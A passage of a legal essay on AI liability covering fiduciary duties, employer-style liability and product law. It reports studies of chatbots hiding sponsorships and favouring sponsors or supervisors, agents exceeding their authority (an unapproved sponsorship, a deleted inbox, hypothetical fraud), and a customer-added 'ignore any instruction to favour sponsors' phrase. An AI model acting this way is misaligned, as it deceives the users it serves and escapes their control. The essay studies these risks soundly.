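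The Schwab case closely parallels a chatbot that favours a sponsor. Schwab chose a setting that made it money, and the software applied that setting to every client. The SEC could compare the firm's internal analyses with its public statements, so it did not have to show what the algorithm "intended". Clients could see how much cash they held, but not those analyses.

However, the SEC relied on the act's antifraud provisions and alleged that Schwab had misled its clients. An adviser can often keep a conflict of interest if it discloses the conflict fully and the client gives informed consent. The case therefore supports a duty to be honest about conflicts more strongly than a duty to avoid them.

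### Chatbots sold as advisers and companions

In April 2026, Marks's *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* offered an explanation of why the category had failed for platforms but might succeed for AI. Fiduciary law has always required a defined purpose, a real delegation by the beneficiary, and vulnerability that comes from trust. Platforms lacked all three, since people who scroll through Facebook have not asked it to decide anything for them. But companies now market AI systems as advisers, therapists and companions, and encourage the kind of trust that platforms never sought. This largely answers Khan and Pozen's point about expertise, because a chatbot does give individual advice and may need sensitive information to do so.

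Marks would have courts look at how a company markets and designs a system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how people rely on it. Chatbots differ in how they present themselves. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,536 answers to shopping questions. When ChatGPT recommended products, it expressed a preference in the first person 79% of the time, compared with 7% for Google's Gemini and 2% for the AI Overviews in Google Search. Under Marks's test, this would count towards OpenAI owing a duty that Google might not owe.

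The duty would fall on the deployer and extend only as far as the role its system had taken on. A company that offers a therapy chatbot could not exploit its users' emotional reliance, take kickbacks for recommendations, or escape the duty through standard terms of service, but it would not become their doctor. Marks believes that courts can impose this duty without new legislation. The difficult case is a general-purpose assistant that is not presented as an adviser but receives medical questions. Marks places such systems at the far end of a spectrum, where users project authority onto them, and the case for a duty is weakest there.

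Lange's paper, published in August 2026, applies fiduciary duties to general-purpose assistants through a different argument, which starts from the developer's control. The developer chooses how an assistant is trained, what personality it has and what it remembers, and can change any of this later. Users can't inspect those choices, and they depend on them more as they share more of their lives. By designing an assistant to appear attentive and concerned, the developer in effect undertakes to act for the user. An assistant that someone has used for months, with saved personal details and custom instructions, would meet Lange's test. If one company develops the model and another deploys it, each owes duties for what it controls.

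Lange is strictest about engagement, meaning how often and how long people use a product. Developers can improve their assistants using signals that track real benefit to users without creating a conflict of interest. User satisfaction is an imperfect signal because people tend to like answers that agree with them, and relying on it mainly concerns the duty of care. It becomes a matter of the duty of loyalty if the developer leaves a known flaw in place because correcting it would reduce use. Using measures tied to keeping users or earning money from them is a direct conflict of interest.

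A financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice, and a firm can keep the people who advise apart from those paid on sales. But an assistant trained to increase engagement has the conflict of interest built into its answers. Lange proposes separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that shape the assistant's behaviour, having outsiders review whether training serves users' interests, and recording the reasons for decisions. If these measures can't keep engagement from shaping the answers, the developer must stop the conflicted activity. For an assistant funded by advertising, that could mean charging users instead.

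The duty of care can also be hard to reconcile with confidentiality. Some harms build up over months, such as a delusion that an agreeable chatbot keeps confirming, and only the developer can see the pattern across many conversations. Lange argues that a developer who could look for such patterns and doesn't is already in breach. But looking for them means observing users more closely, and Lange acknowledges that the duty to know is also a form of power over users. These proposals concern how developers should organise themselves, and no court has to enforce them.

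Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, argues that the companies that design and deploy a chatbot can owe its users a duty of loyalty, in response to the common objection that a tool can't owe loyalty to anyone. These companies currently owe users no fiduciary duty. Erickson gives more weight to the objection that a chatbot with a duty to protect its users would become overbearing, for example by refusing to answer questions about vaping. A human adviser usually explains the risks and leaves the decision to the client, and Erickson would expect a chatbot to do the same.

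*The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026), by the law firm ZwillGen, describes how the duty could disappear without anyone repealing it. A doctor or financial adviser who uses software still owes loyalty to the client. But if one adviser nominally supervises 10,000 accounts that AI manages, nobody is exercising judgement about any particular client. The firm that deploys the AI would still owe duties, but the developer, who shaped its recommendations, would not. ZwillGen sees a possible model in ERISA, the American law on workplace benefit plans. It makes a service provider a fiduciary to the extent that the provider controls a plan's assets or gives investment advice for a fee, even without a contract with the individual members. A similar rule for AI could impose duties on developers directly.

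### Chatbots that pose as licensed professionals

American states have moved faster on chatbots presented as licensed professionals. California's Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, bars companies that develop or deploy AI from using titles or phrases in their systems or advertisements that falsely imply that a licensed health professional is giving the advice. The state's licensing boards enforce the ban. In August 2025, Illinois prohibited AI from providing therapy, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation, though licensed therapists may still use it for administrative tasks. New York's Senate Bill 7263, as introduced in 2025, would let people sue a company whose chatbot gives advice that only a licensed professional may give, even if the company told them they were talking to a machine.

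These measures mostly extend licensing law, which stops unqualified people from passing themselves off as professionals. They do not make the company a fiduciary. A chatbot that openly describes itself as software can comply with the California law and still steer its users towards a sponsor.

Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots comes closer to a duty of loyalty. With some exceptions, a company may not sell or share what users type, and it may not use those messages to target advertising. If the chatbot promotes a product during a conversation, it must label the advertisement and disclose the company's arrangement with the sponsor. But the law still allows sponsorship, and it covers only mental health chatbots.

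### Testing a chatbot for loyalty

ZwillGen doubts that anyone can audit loyalty from outcomes, as they might audit accuracy. One bad recommendation may be an honest mistake. But a tester can ask software the same question hundreds of times and change only who stands to gain from the answer.

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models from seven families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each model played a travel-booking assistant. Its system prompt, the instructions that a deployer writes and users normally don't see, encouraged but did not require it to favour airlines that paid the company commission. A simulated customer then asked for a recommendation, and the model had to choose between a sponsored flight and a similar one at about half the price. The researchers chose the sponsors at random in each trial so that a model's preference for a particular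 airline would not distort the results, and ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight over half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models gave the sponsored recommendation 64% of the time to customers who seemed well off and 49% of the time to customers who seemed poor.

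Other tests showed that a model can be loyal in one respect and not in another. When the customer had already chosen an airline, the models often brought up a sponsor's flight. They did not misstate the facts about either flight, but on average they failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of these cases. In a separate test of ten models, the customer was in financial trouble and the sponsors were payday lenders, whose short, expensive loans can trap borrowers in debt. Nine of the models promoted the lenders in at least 60% of trials, while Claude 4.5 Opus did so in no more than 1%. But when Claude 4.5 Opus mentioned a sponsored flight, it failed to disclose the sponsorship at least 95% of the time.

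Most models recommended fewer sponsored flights when the system prompt told them to consider only the customer's interests, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often still recommended them more than 90% of the time. A company therefore could not prove its loyalty in court by showing that it had told its chatbot to be loyal, and would need to test what the chatbot did.

The customers were simulated, so the study could not show whether real people follow such advice. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), from the same month, suggests that they do. People shopped for books, one in five of which the researchers had randomly marked as sponsored. When a search page gave the sponsored books better placement, 22.4% of people chose one, which is close to chance. When a chatbot tried to persuade them, 61.2% did. Afterwards, they could exchange the book for $1. *Selective Elicitation as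 a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) points out that people in the persuasion group were not significantly less likely to keep their books. They might therefore struggle to prove a loss, which a negligence claim requires but a claim for breach of a duty of loyalty would not.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flight experiment in May 2026 with ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and two older OpenAI models. It also tested adding a short sentence to the customer's message. The table shows how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

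| What the customer added | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Choose the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Put all the flights in a neutral table, then choose the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

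Maier and colleagues conclude that teaching people to ask for a comparison is the strongest remedy they measured. But customers who only asked for an independent adviser, the role a fiduciary fills, got the weakest protection. Customers were best protected when they told the model how to decide, which works for flights because most people know they want a low price. Someone choosing between two medicines usually can't tell the model how to decide, which is why they need an adviser.

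The ten open-weight models promoted payday lenders in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. Maier and colleagues tested the added sentences only on flights, so it is unknown whether one would help with payday loans. They argue that a person in financial distress is in no position to shop around, which leaves the developer's safety training as the remedy. The near-zero rate for Claude 4.5 Opus in the earlier study suggests that such training can work, and a regulator could reasonably demand it.

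The replication also shows how easily such a test can go wrong. In an early attempt, the researchers measured a sponsored rate of 4.7% because the AI model grading the answers ran out of output space before giving its verdict. After they fixed this, the same answers scored 47%, 65% or 71% depending on which model graded them. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight less often than the earlier results implied, perhaps because OpenAI had updated the model without changing its name. A legal limit on sponsored recommendations would mean little unless the regulator also specified the grading method and repeated the test after updates.

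A model can also favour someone without being told to. In *Loyalty Capture* (November 2026), So and Imas asked eight models whether a fictional company should cut spending on research or marketing. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if the company's operating income reached $9.8 million. In half the trials, the company was on course to miss the target by $30,000, and a cut would close the gap. Every model was instructed to be objective, and the instructions differed only in whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor.

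The researchers scored each recommendation from 0, for no cut, to 100, for a complete one. Putting the chief executive's bonus at risk raised the average score by 8.1 points when the model reported to the chief executive and by 4.3 points when it reported to the auditor. So and Imas attribute the 3.8-point difference to the reporting relationship. This is their main result, but it is statistically weak (p = 0.065, on a one-sided test). Comparing the chief executive with the board and auditor combined gave a difference of 4.2 points (p = 0.027). The bonus had no detectable effect on a purchase that did not count towards operating income. Three of the eight models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did not cut significantly more when the bonus was at risk.

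In a follow-up with four models, So and Imas tried to remove the effect. A general instruction to identify conflicts of interest before making a recommendation reduced it by about a quarter, with wide uncertainty. Telling the models that the bonus was a conflict that must not influence the answer reduced it by 81%, from 9.7 points to 1.9. Fiduciary law often relies on general disclosure, but for these models a specific prohibition worked better. So and Imas suggest that a deployer or regulator could run a simple check by keeping the task the same, changing whether the model's supervisor stands to gain, and measuring how far the recommendation moves.

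Such tests can show that a sponsor or supervisor is influencing an AI system's advice. They will not reveal every conflict, because outsiders cannot compare a commercial model with a version trained without the developer's revenue in mind. Regulators would also need to see system prompts, sponsorship contracts and internal analyses, much as the SEC could in the Schwab case.

### The supplement and the chats

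The health assistant from the opening example recommended a sponsor's supplement. Suppose 20,000 users bought it, each paid $10 too much, and the sponsor paid the company $6 per sale. The users would lose $200,000 altogether, but few would sue over $10. If the company were their fiduciary, a court could order it to give up the $120,000 it earned from the sponsor, even if no user could prove a loss. A regulator or a class of users would still have to bring the case.

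It is uncertain whether the company is a fiduciary under present American law. Marks's argument would be strongest if the company advertised the assistant as a personal health adviser, and a disclaimer in the terms of service should not defeat it. If the company offered a general chatbot that happened to answer a question about vitamins, a court would probably treat it as an ordinary seller. Even then, hiding the sponsorship could break the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive commercial practices. On Lange's view, the developer of the underlying model would be responsible only for what it controlled, and the company, not the developer, agreed to the sponsorship.

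Passing users' chats to an advertiser would breach the duty of confidentiality unless the users had knowingly agreed to it. Under Balkin's version, the advertiser would take on the same duties when it received the data. Without fiduciary duties, whether the chats could be shared would depend on privacy statutes, including health privacy law.

To comply, the company would have to keep sponsors from influencing the assistant's recommendations, or at least obtain real consent to the arrangement. It could not assume that an instruction in the system prompt would make the assistant disclose a sponsorship. It would need to test the assistant on the same health questions with and without the sponsor, and repeat the test whenever the developer updated the model. It would also have to stop selling chats.

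The fiduciary category helps less with the other two wrongs. The wrong advice about medicine could breach the duty of care, but the user could make much the same claim in negligence. The pharmacy that received the unwanted $900 order can't use the category at all, because the company owes its loyalty to its users. An assistant that puts its user first might even have a reason to get around a pharmacy's ban on bots if that pharmacy has the lowest price.

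## From 2020: AI systems as employees

A fiduciary owes its duties to its client, so a stranger it harms cannot rely on them. An employer, however, can be liable to anyone its staff injure in the course of their work, even if it hired and supervised them with care. If courts treated an AI system as an employee of the business that runs it, a victim would not have to prove that the business itself did anything wrong. Lior (2020) argued for this result in *AI Entities as AI Agents*. Later writers have tested the idea on problems that rarely arise with human staff, such as how to tell whether a machine was careless.

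### When an employer pays

Lawyers call the rule *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". The victim has to show that whoever caused the harm was an employee and committed a wrong within the scope of the job.

Employment depends mainly on control. A business that directs how someone does the work is usually that person's employer. A homeowner who orders a new roof and leaves the method to the roofer has hired an independent contractor, and is generally not liable for the roofer's carelessness. American courts also consider how much skill the work takes, how long the relationship lasts, and whether both sides believe they are employer and employee.

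The employee must also have broken a duty, as the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe stresses in work on AI. If a delivery driver takes reasonable care and still hits a cyclist, neither the driver nor the employer is liable in negligence.

The scope of the job covers the tasks the employer assigned and other conduct under the employer's control. The employer is liable for an accident a driver causes on a coffee stop between deliveries (a "detour"), but not for one the driver causes while taking the van to another city to see a friend (a "frolic").

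An employer can also be liable for its own carelessness in hiring, training or supervising. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, cites a 2023 decision in which New York's highest court allowed such a claim against the investment bank PJT Partners. An employee of the bank had defrauded an outsider, and the court emphasised that the bank knew or should have known of a special risk of fraud from the employee's past behaviour. Such a claim is easier to apply to software, because nobody has to decide whether the software did wrong. But the victim must prove that the company was careless, which *respondeat superior* does not require.

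### Lior's choice of analogy

Lior accepts that a poor comparison can distort the law, but thinks judges cannot avoid comparisons when they face a new technology, and that critics have offered no better method. Lior's remedy is to keep checking the analogy against both general principles and new cases, and to replace it when it stops fitting. Judges did this with the internet, which some first likened to a highway. Lior applies the same check to the main analogies proposed for AI.

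| Analogy | Who pays | Lior's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The maker, if the victim proves a defect | Few victims can prove a defect in a system whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct |
| Animal | The owner, always for a wild animal, but for a tame one only if the owner knew it was dangerous | AI systems do not divide into wild and tame, and people build them for a purpose |
| Slave, as in Roman law | The owner, sometimes up to a limit | Agency law gives the same result without a comparison that the public would reject |
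| Electronic person | The AI system itself | It has no money, and giving it duties would probably lead to giving it rights |

Lior concludes that all of these involve a human principal who is responsible for something that cannot pay, so the best analogy is a legal agent, specifically a "servant", the older legal word for an employee. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* treats computer programs as mere instruments "at present", but Lior thinks AI has since outgrown that description.

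Lior would identify the principal by asking who has the most control over the system and is best placed to reduce the harm or insure against it. That could be the developer, the business that bought the system, or several parties at once. In the lawsuit over Workday's hiring tools, courts have already had to consider how to divide responsibility between a software supplier and its customers. Lior regards the difficulty of identifying the principal as manageable, but it makes the analogy less simple, and simplicity is part of its appeal.

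The principal would be strictly liable. Lior's main argument is that courts applying negligence law examine how carefully someone does a thing, but seldom whether they should do so much of it. Suppose the company behind the health assistant earns $3 million from it, its wrong medical advice causes $4 million of injuries, and the only safeguard costs $6 million. Under the cost test for negligence, the company may leave out the safeguard because it costs more than the injuries, so the company keeps its $3 million and the patients bear their losses. Under strict liability, the company would pay for the injuries and lose $1 million, which gives it a reason to withdraw the assistant or limit it to questions it handles well.

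Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, prefers negligence partly because it better accounts for benefits that nobody pays the company for. If the same assistant also prevents $5 million of harm to its users by catching dangerous drug combinations, shutting it down would leave people worse off.

Mihailis Diamantis's related "labor model" treats an algorithm as a company's employee if the company has substantial control over it and benefits substantially from it. Brady objects in *Beyond Respondeat Superior* that an employee can depart from what the company wants, whereas an AI system carries out the company's design. Brady would treat the system as part of the company. The objection is strongest for software that a company builds for itself. A business that rents a general-purpose model did not design it, and may be as surprised by its behaviour as by a new employee's.

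### Agents without intentions

Many legal rules depend on what someone knew or intended, so a company might hope to avoid them by giving the work to software. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that nobody should owe less care because they replaced a person with a program. They describe AI systems as agents that create risks but have no intentions, and propose judging them by objective standards, which do not depend on anyone's state of mind. Courts already do this in negligence cases, where good intentions do not excuse unreasonable behaviour.

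Courts could apply this in two ways. They could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Or, where a rule requires knowledge or recklessness, they could ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably. The second approach would help customers whom a chatbot misleads without anyone at the company realising, because they would have to show that the company was careless, but not that somebody there knew the statement was false.

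Ayres and Balkin base their case for the change on why the law sometimes protects people who meant no harm. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that a state could not convict someone for online threats without proving that the person understood their threatening character, because people might otherwise censor themselves for fear of a mistake. Software has no liberty to protect and does not become afraid to speak. Some of the concern remains, though, because the threat of lawsuits might lead developers to make their software refuse harmless requests.

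Like employment law, the essay distinguishes liability for an agent's acts from liability for failing to train or supervise it. But its main example moves away from the employee comparison. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for someone, Ayres and Balkin would treat the chatbot as a badly designed product, not a careless journalist. They would ask whether its designers had chosen the training data carefully, tested the chatbot, and installed filters against defamatory answers.

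### What counts as carelessness in a machine

Ramakrishnan sees little difficulty when an AI system does something that would be a deliberate wrong if a person did it, such as hiring a hitman. On this view, a system that pursues goals has intentions in the sense the law needs, whether or not it is conscious. Ayres and Balkin take a different approach, but both would let a court hold somebody responsible.

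Negligence is harder to apply to a model, because it concerns how someone weighed a risk. A court could sometimes say that a model ignored an obvious danger. But a model that produces a medical diagnosis may not reason in a way a court can follow, so the court may have no decision to call unreasonable.

Some scholars suggest comparing error rates instead, so that a diagnostic system is negligent if it makes more mistakes than careful doctors do. Ramakrishnan calls the difficulty of choosing the comparison the "baseline problem". If nearly all doctors come to use the same system, their error rate will match the system's, so the system can never fall below the standard. A general-purpose assistant may have nothing to be compared with. If an assistant that runs a house malfunctions and burns it down, no human occupation has a comparable error rate. Comparing the assistant with other AI systems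 requires choosing which ones, since they differ in their models, computing power, tools and tasks.

Ramakrishnan's deeper objection is that the model's conduct is the wrong thing to judge. Suppose a user asks whether a wild mushroom is edible, and the model wrongly says yes. If the model invented the answer, it resembles a professional who makes things up. If it took the answer from a faulty database that the developer supplied, a court would have to decide whether the model should have distrusted its developer. If the court found that the model had behaved reasonably, the developer would escape this form of liability, even though the database was the developer's mistake.

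The employee comparison could also encourage worse safety measures. If a model can find security flaws that criminals could exploit, its developer could either train it to refuse suspicious requests or check users' identities before giving them access. Refusals make the model look careful, so a developer liable for the model's carelessness has a reason to choose them, even if identity checks would prevent more misuse. Ramakrishnan would instead ask only whether the developer behaved reasonably.

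### Losses that negligence law leaves out

Treating an AI agent as an employee would make its employer liable for its fraud, and Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law must find a way to match this advantage. Negligence law generally doesn't require people to take care to avoid causing strangers purely financial loss. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that a lender who lost money by relying on a company's carelessly approved accounts could not recover in negligence from the accountants. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to keep an online business profitable, and the agent defrauds someone to do it. By the same rule, the victim has no negligence claim against a developer who never tested the agent for dishonesty.

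Ramakrishnan calls these gaps "remedial black holes". Others concern severe emotional distress and wrongful detention, for example when a shop's security system locks in an innocent customer. Employer-style liability could fill many of them, but only where a court could plausibly call the defendant the employer. It would not reach a testing firm that missed the problem or a supplier of bad training data.

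Ramakrishnan would instead extend negligence law. Developers would have a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do what would be a deliberate wrong or a crime if a person did it. The PJT case offers some support, because the bank had to answer for failing to guard against a known risk of fraud. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer is more closely connected to the wrong than a bank is, since it made the agent rather than just hiring it.

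If a model clearly malfunctioned, for instance by encouraging a user's suicide, a jury could also find the developer careless without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. Courts already draw similar inferences from some accidents under product and negligence law. The change would help victims because few people outside the AI companies have the expertise to explain a developer's mistakes in court, and many of those who do used to work for the companies.

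*Respondeat superior* also partly solves the problem of a wrongdoer who cannot pay. Employees often have too little money to compensate their victims, and software has none, but in either case the victims can collect from the employer. The employer may also have too little to cover the harm, however. Suppose a developer worth $2 billion faces a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer can lose at most $2 billion, so its own expected loss is $20 million. Liability alone gives it no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention.

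Ramakrishnan warns that the incentives could worsen after a disaster, because a developer that expects a ruinous judgment may take further risks, hoping to earn enough to survive. The prospect of lawsuits can also discourage companies from investigating and disclosing dangers. Legislators could respond with extra damages for companies that fail to investigate, or personal liability for directors. Ramakrishnan doubts that this would be enough and wants independent experts or officials to check developers' safety work before harm occurs. In 2024 Ramakrishnan had argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature, but Ramakrishnan says in the later article that highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging.

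### Agents that leave their task

The law needs the idea of a frolic because human employees have private lives. Lior argues that AI systems have none and serve their principals from the moment they are switched on, so nothing they do can fall outside the scope of the job. The danger is "excessive loyalty", in which a system takes extreme measures to complete its task.

Ramakrishnan disagrees, giving the example of an agent that is supposed to buy party supplies but defrauds someone in an unrelated conversation. Treating the fraud as part of the agent's job would strain the doctrine. The comparison to employees fails more completely for open models, which anyone can download and run. Once a model leaves the developer's control, it no longer acts on the developer's behalf, just as a charity that trains a young person is not responsible for what that person later does in another job.

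*Acting with AI* (Yao, June 2026) keeps the frolic rule and uses it to divide responsibility between users and developers. Courts would consult the system's log of the user's instructions and its own actions to determine whether the user had set a goal, whether a chain of steps connected that goal to the harmful act, whether the act was within the system's permissions, and whether the system took a high-risk step without confirmation.

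In one of Yao's cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Yao does not call this a frolic, because the sponsorship was a means to what Heyneman wanted. Heyneman set the goal and left the method to the agent, as people do with independent contractors. The developer or deployer may therefore be liable if it set no spending limit and required no approval.

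Yao applies the frolic doctrine only to systems that replace the user's goal with another, such as a companion chatbot that starts encouraging self-harm. The user then bears no responsibility, and the developer is strictly liable for a design defect. This protects users from blame for things they never asked for. But the victim can sue only the developer, because software, unlike a human employee on a frolic, can't be sued. That claim may be hard to win. Despite the "strict liability" label, design claims usually depend on whether a reasonable alternative existed. A user who pleads a frolic may also come close to arguing that the AI acted on its own, a defense that California's AB 316 forbids.

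### Whether ordinary tort law copes

Herbosch argues in *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) that scholars exaggerate how unusual AI is. Tort law, which decides when people must compensate those they harm, has never required a defendant to foresee the exact accident, only the kind of harm. The kinds of harm AI causes are mostly familiar.

Deployers would remain liable only for negligence, but the better they understood the system, the more care they would owe. A doctor who uses a simple classification tool, with full warnings about its limits, has made an informed choice and should face something close to strict liability. People who ride in self-driving cars cannot understand everything that might go wrong, so courts should expect less care from them.

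Causation is often the hardest thing for a victim to prove, because even a well-trained system makes mistakes. Herbosch points out that patients suing doctors have long had the same problem, and that some courts compensate them for a lost chance. Suppose careful supervision would have given a patient a 40% chance of avoiding a $400,000 injury. Under the ordinary rule the patient gets nothing, because the carelessness probably made no difference. Under the lost-chance rule the patient could receive 40% of the loss, or $160,000. For cases outside medicine, Herbosch suggests shifting the burden of proof to the company, which would give it a reason to keep good records.

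Herbosch is less satisfied with the law on developers, arguing that they should in principle pay for all harm their systems cause, unless a deployer made an informed choice or the system brings large benefits to others. The law could come closer to this by treating poor training as a manufacturing defect, for which American law imposes strict liability. Herbosch rejects the claim that AI needs a new body of law, but wants developers to face stricter rules than they do now.

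### Insurance and supervision

Insurers have to classify AI errors before the courts have settled their legal status. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary Li sorts them by the kind of loss. If an agent leaks a company's passwords to an outside service, the loss falls under cyber insurance. If it sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong person, the loss falls under errors and omissions cover, which pays for professional mistakes. If two companies' agents exchange confidential details about their clients, both kinds of policy may be involved.

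Li treats AI agents as tools that their owners are responsible for, and thinks the law is more settled than the price of insurance. An agent can behave differently on different occasions, and it may leave too few records to explain why. When OpenClaw, an open-source agent, deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI laboratory, it was not easy to work out exactly what had happened.

The precautions a careful employer takes with new staff have close equivalents for AI. Vetting means testing the system on the actual job before customers use it. Limited access means giving it only the files, accounts and money that the job needs. Supervision requires records that someone reads, but people who watch a mostly reliable system tend to lose concentration, as Brady notes. Someone on duty must also be able and authorized to stop the system, even halfway through a task.

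Some coding agents already ask for permission before they edit files or use the internet. Yao argues that such checks focus on technical risks, and that systems should also ask before they commit a user to a large payment or publish accusations about someone. A company must be more cautious about a model's faults than about a single recruit's bad habits, because a fault in a model can reach every customer at once, while a recruit's habits affect only that person's customers.

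### The wrong medical advice

The health assistant wrongly told 10 of its 1 million users to stop taking a medicine, and each suffered a $400,000 injury. If the assistant were an employee, its most obvious employer would be the company that deployed it. Answering questions about medicines was the assistant's job, so the company could not argue that the advice fell outside the scope of its employment.

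The patients would still have to show that the assistant was careless. Suppose that careful pharmacists advising the same people would have made this mistake 20 times. If a court compared error rates, the assistant would have done better than the pharmacists, and the patients would receive nothing. But a good overall record does not excuse a pharmacist who overlooked a warning. If a court judged each of the assistant's answers separately, as it would a person's, the company could owe the full $4 million, even if the only safeguard cost $6 million. The employee comparison therefore helps these patients only if courts judge each answer separately.

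After paying, an employer can sometimes seek reimbursement from a careless employee. The assistant has no money, so the company would depend on its contract with the developer to recover the payment.

Much of this argument would be unnecessary if a cheap precaution existed. Suppose the assistant tells 1 user in 200 to stop a prescribed medicine, rightly or wrongly, and the company could have a pharmacist check each of those answers first for $20. Checking all 5,000 answers would cost $100,000, while checking one answer for every user would cost $20 million. If the $100,000 of checks would have prevented most of a $4 million loss, a company that omitted them would itself be negligent, and the patients would not need to prove anything about the assistant's state of mind or legal status.

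## From 2021: chatbots as products in American courts

American courts developed product liability law so that people hurt by defective goods would not have to work out who had been careless. The same law would help people harmed by chatbots, who rarely know how a developer trained or tested its model. But judges wrote it for goods like cars and water heaters, and have usually left services and ideas to other parts of the law. Chatbots have something in common with goods, services and ideas, so companies sued over them often begin by arguing that they do not sell a product.

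### What the label adds

SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, an article on California law, traces strict product liability to the growth of factories and wholesalers. People who bought from a shop had no contract with the manufacturer, which often ruled out a warranty claim if the product injured them. To prove negligence, they had to find a mistake in a long production process. In a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, Roger Traynor, a judge on the California Supreme Court, argued that manufacturers should pay even without a contract or proof of negligence, because they can anticipate hazards and insure against them. In 1963 he wrote the court's opinion adopting that view.

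Modern product law allows three kinds of claim. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's design, such as one cracked bottle in a good batch. A design defect affects every item because the design itself is dangerous. A failure to warn occurs when the maker doesn't tell buyers about a risk it should have disclosed. Lawsuits over chatbots mostly allege design defects and failures to warn.

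California courts judge a product's design by two tests. Under the consumer-expectations test, the product must be as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-benefit test, which other states often call risk-utility, the design's benefits must outweigh its risks, given the cost and feasibility of a safer alternative.

Weighing risks against alternatives is much like the test for negligence, but it differs in two ways. The jury judges the product, not the company's behaviour, so a company that tested diligently can still lose. And in California, once an injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks, whereas in a negligence case the burden of proof stays with the injured person.

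Juries in product cases sometimes add punitive damages, meant to punish the company, to the victim's compensation. According to Rinkerman (2026), in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, they have done so where a company knew of a danger and gave no warning, or knew of an increased risk and failed to study it adequately. Rinkerman also mentions oversight by the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency that coordinates recalls. But a judge's decision to treat something as a product in one lawsuit does not by itself place it under that agency, just as Britain's tax fiction about divers did not carry over into a treaty.

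### From a mushroom guide to a speed filter

Two mushroom enthusiasts used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, which had bought finished copies from a British firm and had neither written nor edited the text. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled against them.

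The judges said that a book's paper and print may be a product, but its ideas are not. They worried that strict liability would stop authors from writing about anything that might lead to an injury, and quoted a New York court that had given beekeeping as an example. Strict liability can also discourage inventors, but the judges found the loss of some inventions much less disturbing than the loss of ideas.

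The mushroom enthusiasts' best argument was that several courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, although a chart is also a sheet of paper with information on it. The judges replied that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, whereas a mushroom guide is like a book about how to use a compass. They suggested that software "that fails to yield the result for which it was designed" might also count as a product.

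The court also rejected the negligence claim, because a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of the books it sells unless it takes that duty on. This part of the ruling helps an AI developer less, because a developer builds the system that composes the answer and can test it before release. In that respect, it is more like the book's authors than a firm that distributed copies.

Thirty years later, the same court allowed a lawsuit over the design of Snapchat, a messaging app. Its "speed filter" let users record how fast they were moving. In 2017 three young men died in Wisconsin when their car left the road at more than 100 miles an hour, shortly after one of them opened the filter. Their parents alleged that many users believed Snapchat would reward them for passing 100. Snap, the company behind the app, relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online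 services from liability for what other people post.

In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar parents from suing Snap for negligent design of Snapchat's speed filter. The court reasoned that a company's duty to design a product safely does not depend on what its users publish. Because the claim was for negligence, the court did not decide whether strict liability covers apps. But the ruling gave lawyers a reason to write complaints about an app's features instead of its users' messages.

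### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters or celebrities. Sewell Setzer III began using it in April 2023, at age 14, and became attached to a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. Setzer became withdrawn and left the school basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app attributed the trouble to social media. Setzer died by suicide in February 2024, minutes after a last exchange with the chatbot.

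Megan Garcia, Setzer's mother, sued the company, its founders and Google, where the founders had previously worked on similar models. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida denied most of the defendants' request to dismiss the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's account is true, so the order made no findings about what caused Setzer's death.

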